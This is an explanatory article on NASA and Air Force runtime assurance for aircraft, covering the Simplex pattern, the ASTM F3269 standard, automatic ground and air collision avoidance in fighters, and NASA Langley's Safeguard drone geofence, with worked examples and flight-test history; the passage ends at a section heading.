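# NASA and Air Force runtime assurance programs for autonomous aircraft

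## What a runtime guard is and who built them

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping an aircraft safe when nobody has shown in advance that its pilot, autopilot or planning software will always fly it safely. Trusted equipment on board, called a runtime guard, monitors the aircraft and overrides the controller when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), often together with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have built these guards for fighters, drones and helicopters. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, by Hook and Skoog, traces the oldest line of work, automatic ground collision avoidance, from the mid-1980s to its use in the F-16 fleet in 2014 and 2015.

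### The certification problem

Regulators ordinarily want evidence that an aircraft is safe before it flies. Engineers call this design-time assurance, and for airborne software it follows DO-178C, a guideline from the standards body RTCA. Developers write requirements, test the program against them, and measure which code the tests exercised. They must account for any code the tests missed, because it may do something nobody asked for. Cofer (2020) explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this method fails for a neural network because nothing in the network's code traces back to a requirement, so exercising all of it reveals little about unintended behaviour.

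The rigour required of developers depends on the design assurance level, a grade from A (strictest) to E that reflects the harm a failure could cause. At the strict end, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, put the threshold in commercial aviation at one failure in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so flight testing alone cannot show that the threshold is met. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, argued that ground testing cannot show it either, because software that adapts or reacts to its surroundings can meet a nearly infinite number of situations. They proposed proving instead that a simpler mechanism bounds the software's behaviour while it runs, which moves the burden of analysis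 to that mechanism.

Cost is a second motive. In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), from the University of Tulsa, AFRL, the FAA and NASA, reported that a simple two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, sometimes more than the aeroplane was worth. They blamed certification for keeping cheaper autopilots off the market. To anyone uneasy about flying uncertified software, they replied that certified software isn't exhaustively tested either, and that the usual process builds confidence through reviews and checklists. The reply is fair, but it leaves safety depending mostly on the guard.

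### The parts of a guard

For example, a neural network might steer a small quadcopter that must not cross a geofence, a boundary in the air. The network is the untrusted controller, the component whose safety nobody has established. Four trusted parts run beside it. The input checker reads position and speed from the sensors and rejects implausible values. The monitor uses the checked values to compute whether the drone can still stop short of the fence. The fallback is a simple braking manoeuvre. The switch connects either the network or the fallback to the motors, never both, and only the monitor can operate it.

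The runtime guard pattern comes from Simplex, which Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, Schierman, DeVore and Richards took Simplex as the starting point for their work for AFRL. In Simplex, a simple, well-verified controller backs up a high-performance one. The monitor's correctness does not depend on what is inside the untrusted controller, so engineers can replace the neural network without verifying the guard again.

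The monitor must allow for the drone's braking distance, the delay before braking starts, and what the network might do during that delay. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is v²/2a, or 10 metres. If half a second passes between the sensor reading and the start of braking, the drone covers another 5 metres at steady speed, so the monitor must trip at least 15 metres from the fence. If the network instead accelerates towards the fence at 5 metres per second squared during the delay, which nobody can rule out for an untrusted controller, the distance rises to just over 21 metres.

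### What the safety argument needs

The monitor has to trip early enough for the fallback to prevent a violation. At 12 metres from the fence, the drone has broken no rule but is going to. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that violates no limit now. The safe set is a part of the constraint set that the aircraft never leaves if it starts inside and flies under the fallback. A monitor can store the boundary of the safe set, computed before the flight, or simulate the fallback manoeuvre during the flight and check that it ends safely. Stored boundaries need little onboard computing, but calculating them becomes intractable for complicated aircraft. Simulation works better in changing surroundings but depends on an accurate forecast.

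A guard that simulates the untrusted controller and switches to the fallback only when the simulation predicts a violation can switch too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples in which, because of inertia and delay, the fallback can no longer prevent the violation by the time it is predicted. Switching at the edge of the set of states from which the fallback is sure to work restores safety, but it also overrides the untrusted controller in some situations where that controller would have done no harm.

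A nuisance activation is an intervention when the pilot or controller would have stayed safe without it. Wider margins cause more nuisance activations, but narrower margins risk missing a real hazard. Hobbs and colleagues recount that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot thought a single false fly-up would lead pilots to turn the system off. The safety argument should account for the nuisance rate because a guard that has been turned off protects nobody.

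The fallback, for its part, has to work from every state in which the monitor can call it. Hook and colleagues worked through the argument for a cheap autopilot whose fallback is the human pilot:

- The pilot is trained, and answers for the safety of the flight.
- Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
- The guard keeps the autopilot from operating in any region where the aircraft is unsafe or uncontrollable.
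- The guard disengages the autopilot soon enough for the pilot to recover before the aircraft enters such a region.

The last step is hard because it needs evidence about human reaction times as well as software. This difficulty appeared in an early trial at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, where the team deliberately fed a small drone's autopilot unreliable position data. A monitor compared each position with the previous one and gave control to a human pilot when the difference exceeded a preset limit. The handover worked, but the monitor tripped several times in each flight, and the switch became so routine that at times the team could not tell whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying. They concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and forceful alert.

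All of this depends on accurate sensor readings. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed inertial navigation system could lead ground collision avoidance to roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the industry standard for these guards, therefore requires two kinds of check. Data conditioning catches obviously impossible readings, such as a voltage out of range. Dynamic consistency checking compares independent measurements using known models of behaviour. A wrong reading that is plausible and consistent with the other measurements would pass both checks.

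Finally, the switch must not fail. ASTM requires it to follow only the monitor's selection and to pass on commands from exactly one source at all times. The designer must also prevent harmful jolts during changeover, and should prevent chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between controller and fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, hold that the guard's parts need the same assurance level as the job the untrusted controller does. If a failure in that job could kill people, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A.

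That requirement is practical only if the guard is much simpler than the component it guards, and Cofer asked whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than a learned component. They probably can for a fence. Guarding against collisions with other aircraft is harder, because they move and some do not broadcast their position. Detect and avoid is the task of sensing those aircraft and manoeuvring to keep a defined safe separation from them, called well clear. Cofer made staying well clear the goal for a guarded collision-avoidance system, conditional on assumptions about how the other traffic behaves.

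### The 2013 study for the Air Force

Matthew Clark of AFRL and his colleagues completed their study in April 2013. Clark credited the original concept of runtime assurance to Barron Associates, a small research company, and Lockheed Martin. He observed that nobody had yet produced a common framework for autonomous vehicles that engineers could implement. He asked specialists in control theory and computer science which algorithms can guarantee safe bounds, how those algorithms can run and switch safely in flight, how designers can be sure the timing holds in the worst case, and how modelling and simulation can speed up the work.

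In one example of a safe bound from the study, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart, and one of them can keep cruising, turn left or turn right. For each choice, the analyst computes the set of relative positions that lead to a conflict. If a position is in the cruise set but not the left-turn set, turning left avoids the conflict. No choice avoids a conflict from a position in all three sets, so the monitor has to trip before the aircraft get there.

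Computing such sets exactly is often impossible. Clark and colleagues cite a proof that, even for a very simple class of systems that combine digital and physical parts, no general procedure can determine whether a system will ever reach a given region. Practical monitors therefore use approximations, and the safety argument has to show that these err on the side of caution.

AFRL followed the study with a three-year program at Barron Associates, under John Schierman, to build a framework covering every layer of control from mission planning down to the control surfaces. It differed from Simplex mainly in allowing several fallbacks. With only one, the advanced but untrusted controller could operate only where that fallback worked, and Hook and colleagues noted that this made the advanced controller hard to justify.

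### The ASTM standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, approved the first edition of its standard F3269 in September 2017. Skoog writes in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* that Armstrong's part in it began with exchanges with the FAA about automatic ground collision avoidance and early autonomy concepts. Hook and Skoog go further, writing that the FAA greeted Armstrong's work as "the golden ring for certifying autonomy" and that ASTM formed a working group to capture the idea behind EVAA, Armstrong's system of several coordinated guards.

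Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, describe a longer history for it that includes Simplex, the 2013 study and the Barron program. The published 2017 diagram supports them in one respect, since it has a single monitor, as Simplex does. The exchanges with the FAA explain how the standard came about better than they explain its architecture.

ASTM calls the untrusted controller the complex function and the fallback the recovery function. The designer sets two boundaries. The outer one marks the limit of safety, and if the aircraft crosses it, the guard has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the monitor must act. An aircraft that crosses the inner boundary may return inside it, and the untrusted controller can then resume. It may also stay between the two boundaries under the fallback, safe but unable to return to normal operation.

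The designer must also compute the guard's coverage, meaning the conditions in which it works at all. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of operating points from which each fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor can detect trouble. Coverage is then

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

A point counts only if at least one monitor and at least one fallback cover it, and the designer must keep the system from being used anywhere else. The formula does not guarantee that the monitor at a given point will call the right fallback, so ASTM covers that with a separate requirement on the monitor.

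The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered drones only. The 2021 revision, still written with drones in mind, allows for crewed aircraft and ground systems, and for a human in the role of either untrusted controller or fallback. A comparison of the two editions by ASTM shows several other changes:

| Subject | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
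|---|---|---|
| What needs a guard | Software whose behaviour is hard to predict | Any software or hardware developed outside accepted assurance practice |
| Term for untrusted parts | "Non-pedigreed" | "Unassured" |
| Timing | A named chain of delays, from sensor input to completed recovery | A general duty to quantify timing and latency, with an example in an appendix |
| Nuisance activations | Manufacturers should strive to minimise them | Designers should set an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification |

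The revision also added designs with several monitors and an arbitrator that picks one course of action when the monitors disagree. Nagarajan and colleagues credit this partly to the EVAA work. ASTM did not prescribe how the arbitrator should choose, a question identified for further research. The revision also aimed to let manufacturers upgrade the untrusted controller after certification with as little new paperwork as possible.

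Following the standard does not by itself certify an aircraft. The designer still has to turn the standard's requirements into requirements for a particular system and then verify those.

### Who ran what

Different organisations ran the main programs, and each guard answers a different hazard.

| Program | Who ran it | Hazard | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | AFRL with NASA and Lockheed Martin | Flying into the ground | Roll to wings level and pull up |
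| Safeguard | NASA Langley | Crossing a geofence | End the flight |
| ICAROUS | NASA Langley | Geofences and other traffic | Fly a detour |
| EVAA | NASA Armstrong, with AFRL, the FAA and the Defense Department as partners | Several at once | Whichever manoeuvre answers the gravest hazard |

NASA developed the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) with participation from the Air Force and the Defense Department. Skoog's *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy* lists NASA Langley, AFRL and the FAA alongside Armstrong in the project that produced EVAA's first phase. The second phase was part of Resilient Autonomy, a project of the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

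## Ground collision avoidance that takes over at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a fighter pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after fainting under high acceleration or losing track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The share of deaths is probably higher because pilots usually have time to eject after an engine failure but have no reason to eject if they don't know they are about to hit the ground.

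Ground collision avoidance began with warning systems. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision avoidance program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six of them with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, concluded that any large further reduction in accidents would need a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

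### From sensing to pull-up

Auto GCAS repeats the first four of these steps continuously throughout the flight:

1. **Sense the aircraft's own state.** Satellite and inertial navigation supply position and motion. The computer needs enough data about the aircraft and the surrounding air to forecast a manoeuvre.
2. **Scan the terrain map.** The pilot loads digital elevation data before take-off. The computer looks up the ground ahead and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points.
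3. **Predict the escape path.** The computer works out where the aircraft would go if it began its recovery now.
4. **Compare the two.** It checks whether that path clears the profile with a buffer to spare.
5. **Wait.** While the path clears, the pilot flies undisturbed. As the margin runs out, chevrons converge on the head-up display and a warning sounds.
6. **Roll upright and pull up.** When the path is about to touch the buffer, the flight computer rolls the wings level and pulls at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
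7. **Return control.** Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has it back.

The monitor avoids the late switching that Miller and colleagues found because it predicts the path the aircraft would fly under the fallback rather than under the pilot.

Auto GCAS has less exclusive control during a recovery than ASTM's rule of a single command source would require. The pilot can override the recovery entirely. The first pilot it saved pulled back on the stick during the automatic pull-up, reached 7 g and, by one account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. NASA nonetheless describes Auto GCAS as locking the controls.

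### Why it waits

Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their work, so a system that pulled up early would interfere with their flying, though it would be simpler to make safe. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study for the FAA on bringing the technology to light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) list three established tenets: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They treat the first two as requirements to meet before the third.

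Hobbs and colleagues list what the first two tenets require in practice, including several rules that deliberately leave the pilot unprotected. The recovery must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, at too low a speed, or at an excessive angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). It also must not start if a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed. The pilot must be able to start a recovery, interrupt one, choose the level of protection and turn the whole system off.

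LeClair and colleagues also distinguish nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed, from erroneous ones, which have no obvious cause or come from an anomaly such as a mistake in the terrain database. They classify a nuisance activation as a minor failure and an erroneous one as major or hazardous, because an erroneous activation can create a risk of collision where there was none.

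To find out how long the system should wait, AFRL had pilots fly toward the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns reported that pilots don't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time, which is the time left before a recovery has to begin. The two figures are comparable only if the pilots' 1.5 seconds is also measured to the last workable recovery. It probably is, because at high speed a 5 g pull-up begun 1.5 seconds before impact can already be too late. A conscious pilot who knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up before the trigger point, so a pilot who reaches it probably isn't going to pull up.

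*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) expresses the same idea as a condition on the recovery path, which must approach the buffer above the terrain without entering it. If h(t) is the height of the predicted path above the ground and b is the buffer, the moment to act is when

min h(t) = b

If the minimum is larger, the aircraft could still have waited. If it is smaller, the aircraft will enter the buffer even if it recovers at once.

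### A pull-up in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the F-16 program. An aircraft dives towards flat ground at V = 250 metres per second, at an angle γ of 30 degrees, and recovers at constant speed with a load factor n of 5. One g of the lift offsets the aircraft's weight, which leaves n − 1 to bend its path upwards. The radius of the pull-up is

R = V²/(g(n − 1)) = 250²/(9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,593 m

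and the height lost between the start of the pull and level flight is

R(1 − cos γ) = 1,593 × 0.134 ≈ 213 m

Suppose the computer takes one second to respond and roll the aircraft upright before the pull-up begins. The aircraft descends at 250 × sin 30°, or 125 metres per second, so it loses another 125 metres. With perfect information, the monitor could therefore wait until the aircraft was 338 metres above the ground.

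A real recovery provides a rough check of the formula. In March 2021 Auto GCAS took over an F-22 that was 4,520 feet above the Pacific, flying 42 degrees nose-down at about 800 miles per hour. The jet came within 1,730 feet of the water, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, so it lost 2,790 feet. The formula gives about 2,750 feet for a 5 g pull-up with no delay. The inputs are too rounded to expect such close agreement, and the F-22 may have pulled harder after a short delay.

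Real information is imperfect, so the buffer has to absorb errors in the map and in the computer's model of the aircraft. In the illustrative dive, modest errors have these effects:

| Error | Extra height needed |
|---|---|
| The map puts the ground 20 m too low | 20 m |
| The aircraft achieves 4.5 g instead of 5 g | 30 m |
| The pull takes hold 0.2 seconds late | 25 m |
| The dive is 32 degrees instead of 30 | 36 m |

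All four together add about 117 metres. A buffer that covers them would activate the system roughly 0.9 seconds earlier. Competent pilots pull up at 1.5 seconds, and the earliest planned activation is only 0.7 seconds later, at 0.8, so the buffer alone would make the system interfere with them. Better maps and aircraft models therefore reduce nuisance activations as well as collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues require terrain data accurate enough to limit both.

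Errors in horizontal position matter too. On a 20-degree slope, a 50-metre error can hide 18 metres of rising ground.

### What the guard takes for granted

The F-16 version has one fallback, a pull-up, regardless of the terrain to either side. This suits a powerful fighter, which can usually climb over what lies ahead, but it fails if the terrain is steep enough.

Auto GCAS also relies on the navigation system to determine which way is up and on the flight controls to carry out the recovery manoeuvre, so a detected fault disables it. An undetected fault is more dangerous because the recovery can fly the aircraft into the ground.

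If the aircraft is too slow to sustain 5 g, the system pulls to the maximum angle of attack instead and prompts the pilot to add power, which an unconscious pilot cannot do.

The F-22's version keeps the automatic recovery but replaces the map and terrain scan with a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, a "line in the sky". Map errors can't affect it, but the minimum altitude doesn't change with the terrain. Over mountains, the pilot has to set it above the peaks and give up flying in the valleys, or accept that the system won't protect against hitting the peaks.

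### Flight tests from the AFTI/F-16 to 2010

The early versions flew on the AFTI/F-16 (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration), a research jet. By 1998 the work had become a joint American and Swedish program. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) described a system being considered for both the F-16 and Sweden's JAS 39 fighter. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) reported on its testing, which aimed to eliminate losses from controlled flight into terrain.

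Developing an operational system took further work. The Pentagon wanted to cut its leading causes of accidents by up to 75 percent, and in 2007 NASA and AFRL began the Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology program. Flight tests on a two-seat F-16D started in 2009, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights, more than 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries by the end of that phase.

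The last flight went from the Mojave Desert to Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. The crew flew profiles copied from typical F-16 accidents, in which the system had to act, and also flew very low, where it was not supposed to intervene. Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer on board, saw dirt kicked up off the desert floor but no nuisance activations. Canney had worked on the design since 1989 and was not a neutral witness, but the test was demanding. The crews in all these recoveries, however, were alert and had planned the dive, so evidence about unconscious or disoriented pilots had to come from use in the fleet.

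### Fielding and the count of saves

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its later F-16s, the Block 40 and 50 models, in September 2014. These needed only a software update. Earlier F-16s had analogue flight control computers, so AFRL first had to design digital processor cards for them. The F-35 received the system in 2019, about five years ahead of the Air Force's earlier plan. By the time of the Popular Science article, all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had some form of the system.

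The first save came in November 2014, when the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack. The second came less than two months later, over the Mediterranean. In May 2016, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard fainted in a high-speed turn. The system rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder.

The newest government figure is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli division, repeated its figure in December 2026 while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*). NASA's pages give older totals of 9 and 11 pilots.

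Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, and investigators can disagree. The Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three saves in F-22s, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, citing a separate Defense Department review. In that case, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot in cloud over Alaska rolled past vertical and dived at about 600 miles per hour. The most doubtful case occurred in December 2016, when a pilot was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute. The system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered without further help at 1,430 feet. The Safety Center reasoned that the pilot had not noticed the descent and would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. That is plausible, but it is evidence for the value of the alert more than for the value of automatic recovery.

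AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Confirming that figure would require counting both the saves and every fatal dive in which the system was fitted and switched on.

### Crashes it did not prevent

Several pilots died in aircraft that did not have the system. Matthew LaCourse became disoriented during an intercept and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico in November 2014, the month of the system's first save. William Dubois hit the ground in the Middle East on 1 December. The second pilot the system saved had known both men and wrote that Auto GCAS might have prevented both crashes. The case is stronger for LaCourse, because Dubois was on a landing approach and designers suppress the system during landings. Air Force Reserve Command describes a similar loss in 2001, when test pilot Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer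 died in a jet without the system.

The Navy took longer to adopt the technology. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes budget documents in which the Navy acknowledges that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. For the Marine Corps' older Hornets, Navy engineers built a related system that levels the wings and pulls up, and two test squadrons completed 177 test points with it. Some flights over desert and mountains were solely to check for false activations. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

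Auto GCAS is not designed to prevent some other crashes, even when an aircraft has it. LeClair and colleagues give the example of an interlock that disables the system when the landing gear is down. The system also assumes a working aircraft, and equipment failure can take away what a recovery depends on. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reported that an investigation found the jet had partially lost power. That accident is not evidence of how Auto GCAS performed, but it shows how an aircraft can stop meeting the system's assumption.

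### Collisions with other aircraft

AFRL attributes 24 percent of F-16 operational losses to midair collisions, many of them during mock combat. Its second system, Automatic Air Collision Avoidance (Auto ACAS), is meant to prevent these. Pulling up is not a safe default here because the other aircraft may be above, so Auto ACAS chooses among nine manoeuvres: seven combinations of roll and pull, a push of the nose to pass beneath the other aircraft, and a "maintain" that locks the controls until the danger has passed.

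Each F-16 carries a training pod that normally records flight data, which AFRL used as a radio link between aircraft. The aircraft continually exchange possible escape maneuvers and settle on a compatible pair, which they fly only at the last moment. The design therefore assumes that both aircraft cooperate. An F-16 on a training flight struck a civilian Cessna, killing both people in the Cessna. Auto ACAS could not have coordinated an escape with the Cessna because the Cessna had no pod.

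A third system, Auto ICAS (the "I" stands for integrated), combines the two. A maneuver to avoid another aircraft could fly the fighter into the ground, or a pull-up could put it in another aircraft's path, so the combined system must prioritize between conflicting commands. Lockheed Martin and AFRL flight-tested both Auto ACAS and Auto ICAS. Fleet use did not follow quickly. AFRL had aimed to finish its part by the end of 2017 and leave adoption to the office in charge of each fighter, but some years later its *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* still described the integrated system as near transition.

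### Several ways out for drones and light aircraft

Most aircraft cannot pull 5 g or climb steeply enough to clear a mountain. Suppose a light aircraft flies at 60 metres per second up a valley whose floor rises at 10 degrees, but can sustain a climb of only 5 degrees. Pulling up would only delay the collision. A level turn with 45 degrees of bank has a radius of V²/(g tan 45°), about 367 metres, so the aircraft can turn away if the valley is wide enough.

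NASA's improved version, iGCAS, predicts several such escapes in different directions. The extra paths also reduce nuisance activations, because the system can wait until the last safe moment to start any one of them, whether a left turn, a right turn or a climb. Hook and Skoog say the software was restructured for other aircraft between 2012 and 2017, and Tech Briefs lists demonstrations on an F-16, a small drone and a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine light aeroplane.

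The small drone was DROID, at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center, since renamed Armstrong. The team adapted the software into an application on an Android phone linked to the drone's autopilot. In May 2012 the drone repeatedly avoided rocky slopes and ridgelines with pull-ups or sharp turns, as Unmanned Systems Technology reported in *NASA successfully test Auto GCAS on small UAVs* (2012). Skoog presents one recorded run at 45 knots with a 100-foot buffer. For light aircraft without a digital autopilot, Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* describes a version that runs on a phone or tablet and only warns the pilot. This version is cheap, but it lacks the automatic recovery that distinguished Auto GCAS from earlier warning systems.

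Air Force students also flight-tested the multi-path idea for larger aircraft. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests* (2016), a thesis on that year's Have ESCAPE project, concerned heavy aircraft. Gahan's *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (2019) developed the approach further. Burns had raised the same need for a loaded C-130 transport, which might do better turning away from a mountain than trying to climb over it.

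LeClair and colleagues report the fullest civil trial. The company Blackbird Aerospace connected the iGCAS algorithm to a commercial autopilot and autothrottle and flew 53 sorties over 61.3 hours. The algorithm ran as one of several monitors inside EVAA. The aircraft avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, with few nuisance activations, even though certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g and the team had expected to need more. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the EVAA software.

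The team proposed a goal of no more than one nuisance activation per thousand flight hours for cruise above mountains. A 61-hour trial is too short to show that, because even with no nuisance activations it would support, at 95 percent confidence, only a rate below about one in 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues accept that flight and simulator testing alone will not be enough and call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

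LeClair and colleagues propose judging a system by its risk ratio, which is the risk of collision when the guard is installed divided by the risk without it. The numerator adds three kinds of collision: those the guard was never designed to prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. If a fleet would suffer 100 collisions without a guard, and with one it suffers 10, 5 and 2 of these respectively, the ratio is 0.17. A ratio above one means that the guard makes flying more dangerous. They argue that collisions the guard causes deserve a stricter limit than those it tries and fails to prevent, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reminder that safety systems can bring down aircraft.

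They therefore choose design assurance level C for a light aircraft, two grades below the strictest. Nagarajan and colleagues would ask for stricter assurance wherever a guard replaces a function whose failure could kill someone. The two positions fit different cases. Auto GCAS in a light aircraft backs up a licensed pilot who flies safely almost all the time, so a missed rescue leaves that pilot no worse off than without the system. A drone with an unproven autopilot has no such pilot, so its safety depends far more on the guard.

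## Safeguard, a geofence whose fallback ends the flight

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia built Safeguard for small drones whose autopilots do not meet aviation standards. If a drone is about to cross its geofence and the autopilot does not turn it back, Safeguard can cut power to the motors and let the drone fall.

### Why Langley separated the fence from the autopilot

Drones stray into forbidden airspace because operators make mistakes or equipment fails. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered the protected airspace around Washington, DC.

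Many commercial drones already had geofences, but most of these tended to fail when the drone most needed them. In *SAFEGUARD*, the 2016 paper that introduced the system, Dill, Young and Hayhurst objected that most fences ran on the autopilot's own processor and used the same position data. If the processor fails, the drone loses both its autopilot and its fence, and a software fault in the fence can also upset the autopilot. Most fences also depend on GPS. Buildings and trees block or reflect its signals, and jamming can disrupt them.

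Safeguard has its own processor, battery, GPS receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. It takes no input from the drone during flight and needs no radio link to the ground. Its outputs are optically isolated, so stray electrical signals from the drone cannot enter through them. Safeguard's GPS receiver and the drone's can still lose the same satellites at the same moment because they share an airframe, so Langley left room for a second position source that does not use GPS.

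Safeguard's design follows from Dill, Young and Hayhurst's argument that losing a drone is not catastrophic in itself. Unlike an airliner, a drone has no people on board, so the harm depends on what it hits. If a reliable geofence keeps the drone over ground where it can't hurt anyone, most of its parts need not meet aviation standards, and the costly assurance work can be limited to the geofence.

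### Three nested boundaries

Before take-off, the operator loads one stay-in region and any number of stay-out zones, each a closed polygon with a floor and a ceiling. The outline of each polygon is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. Safeguard adds two more boundaries on the drone's side of it:

- **The terminate boundary** lies at a distance ε from the hard boundary. ε is the farthest the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight.
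- **The warning boundary** lies at a distance ρε, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

In the ASTM standard's terms, the hard boundary is the limit of safety and the terminate boundary is the trigger threshold. The warning boundary gives the untrusted controller time to correct itself before the guard acts.

An illustrative case, ignoring drag and wind, shows the distances involved. A drone flies level at v = 15 metres per second and a height h of 120 metres when its motors stop. It falls for √(2h/g), or about 4.9 seconds, and keeps moving forward as it falls:

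ε = v√(2h/g) ≈ 74 m

With ρ = 1.5, the warning comes at about 111 metres. Other speeds and heights give these figures:

| Speed | Height | Terminate boundary (ε) | Warning boundary (1.5ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 30 m | 12 m | 19 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 37 m | 56 m |
| 5 m/s | 120 m | 25 m | 37 m |
| 15 m/s | 120 m | 74 m | 111 m |

Tripling the speed triples ε, while quadrupling the height only doubles it.

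In the first example, the warning and terminate boundaries are 37 metres apart, a distance the drone would cross in about two and a half seconds at constant speed. As the drone slows, ε shrinks and the terminate boundary moves closer to the fence, leaving more room to brake. If the autopilot takes half a second to react, steady braking at about 1.3 metres per second squared is enough to avoid termination. That is gentle braking for a multirotor, so a drone that reaches the terminate boundary has probably lost control, as the design assumes.

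The buffers also reduce the area where a drone can fly. In the version that Langley prepared for a competition in 2020, they apply regardless of the drone's heading. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and 120 metres up could not use a square field less than 148 metres wide, because every point would be within 74 metres of an edge.

### How Safeguard computes ε

Safeguard recalculates ε throughout the flight. The 2016 version used the drone's position, velocity and attitude, plus a few constants such as its mass, wing area and drag coefficient. In simulations, a hovering multirotor could come down at roughly the same distance in any direction, while a fixed-wing drone's possible paths spread out in a fan ahead of it.

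Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, describe the later calculation, which adds four distances:

1. **The fall.** Safeguard computes a ballistic path, step by step, from the drone's height and its horizontal and vertical speed. It first raises the speeds to allow for a sudden acceleration lasting 0.55 seconds, at a rate the operator sets. The operator can include drag if it is known.
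2. **Navigation error.** This covers uncertainty in the GPS position.
3. **A landing buffer.** The operator enters this by hand.
4. **An edge buffer.** A small allowance covers the smoothing of the polygon's outline.

This version of Safeguard sent the terminate signal if the drone got too close to the fence or broke its altitude limits. It also compared two GPS sources and sent the signal if either failed or if they disagreed too much.

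### Two outputs and several ways to end a flight

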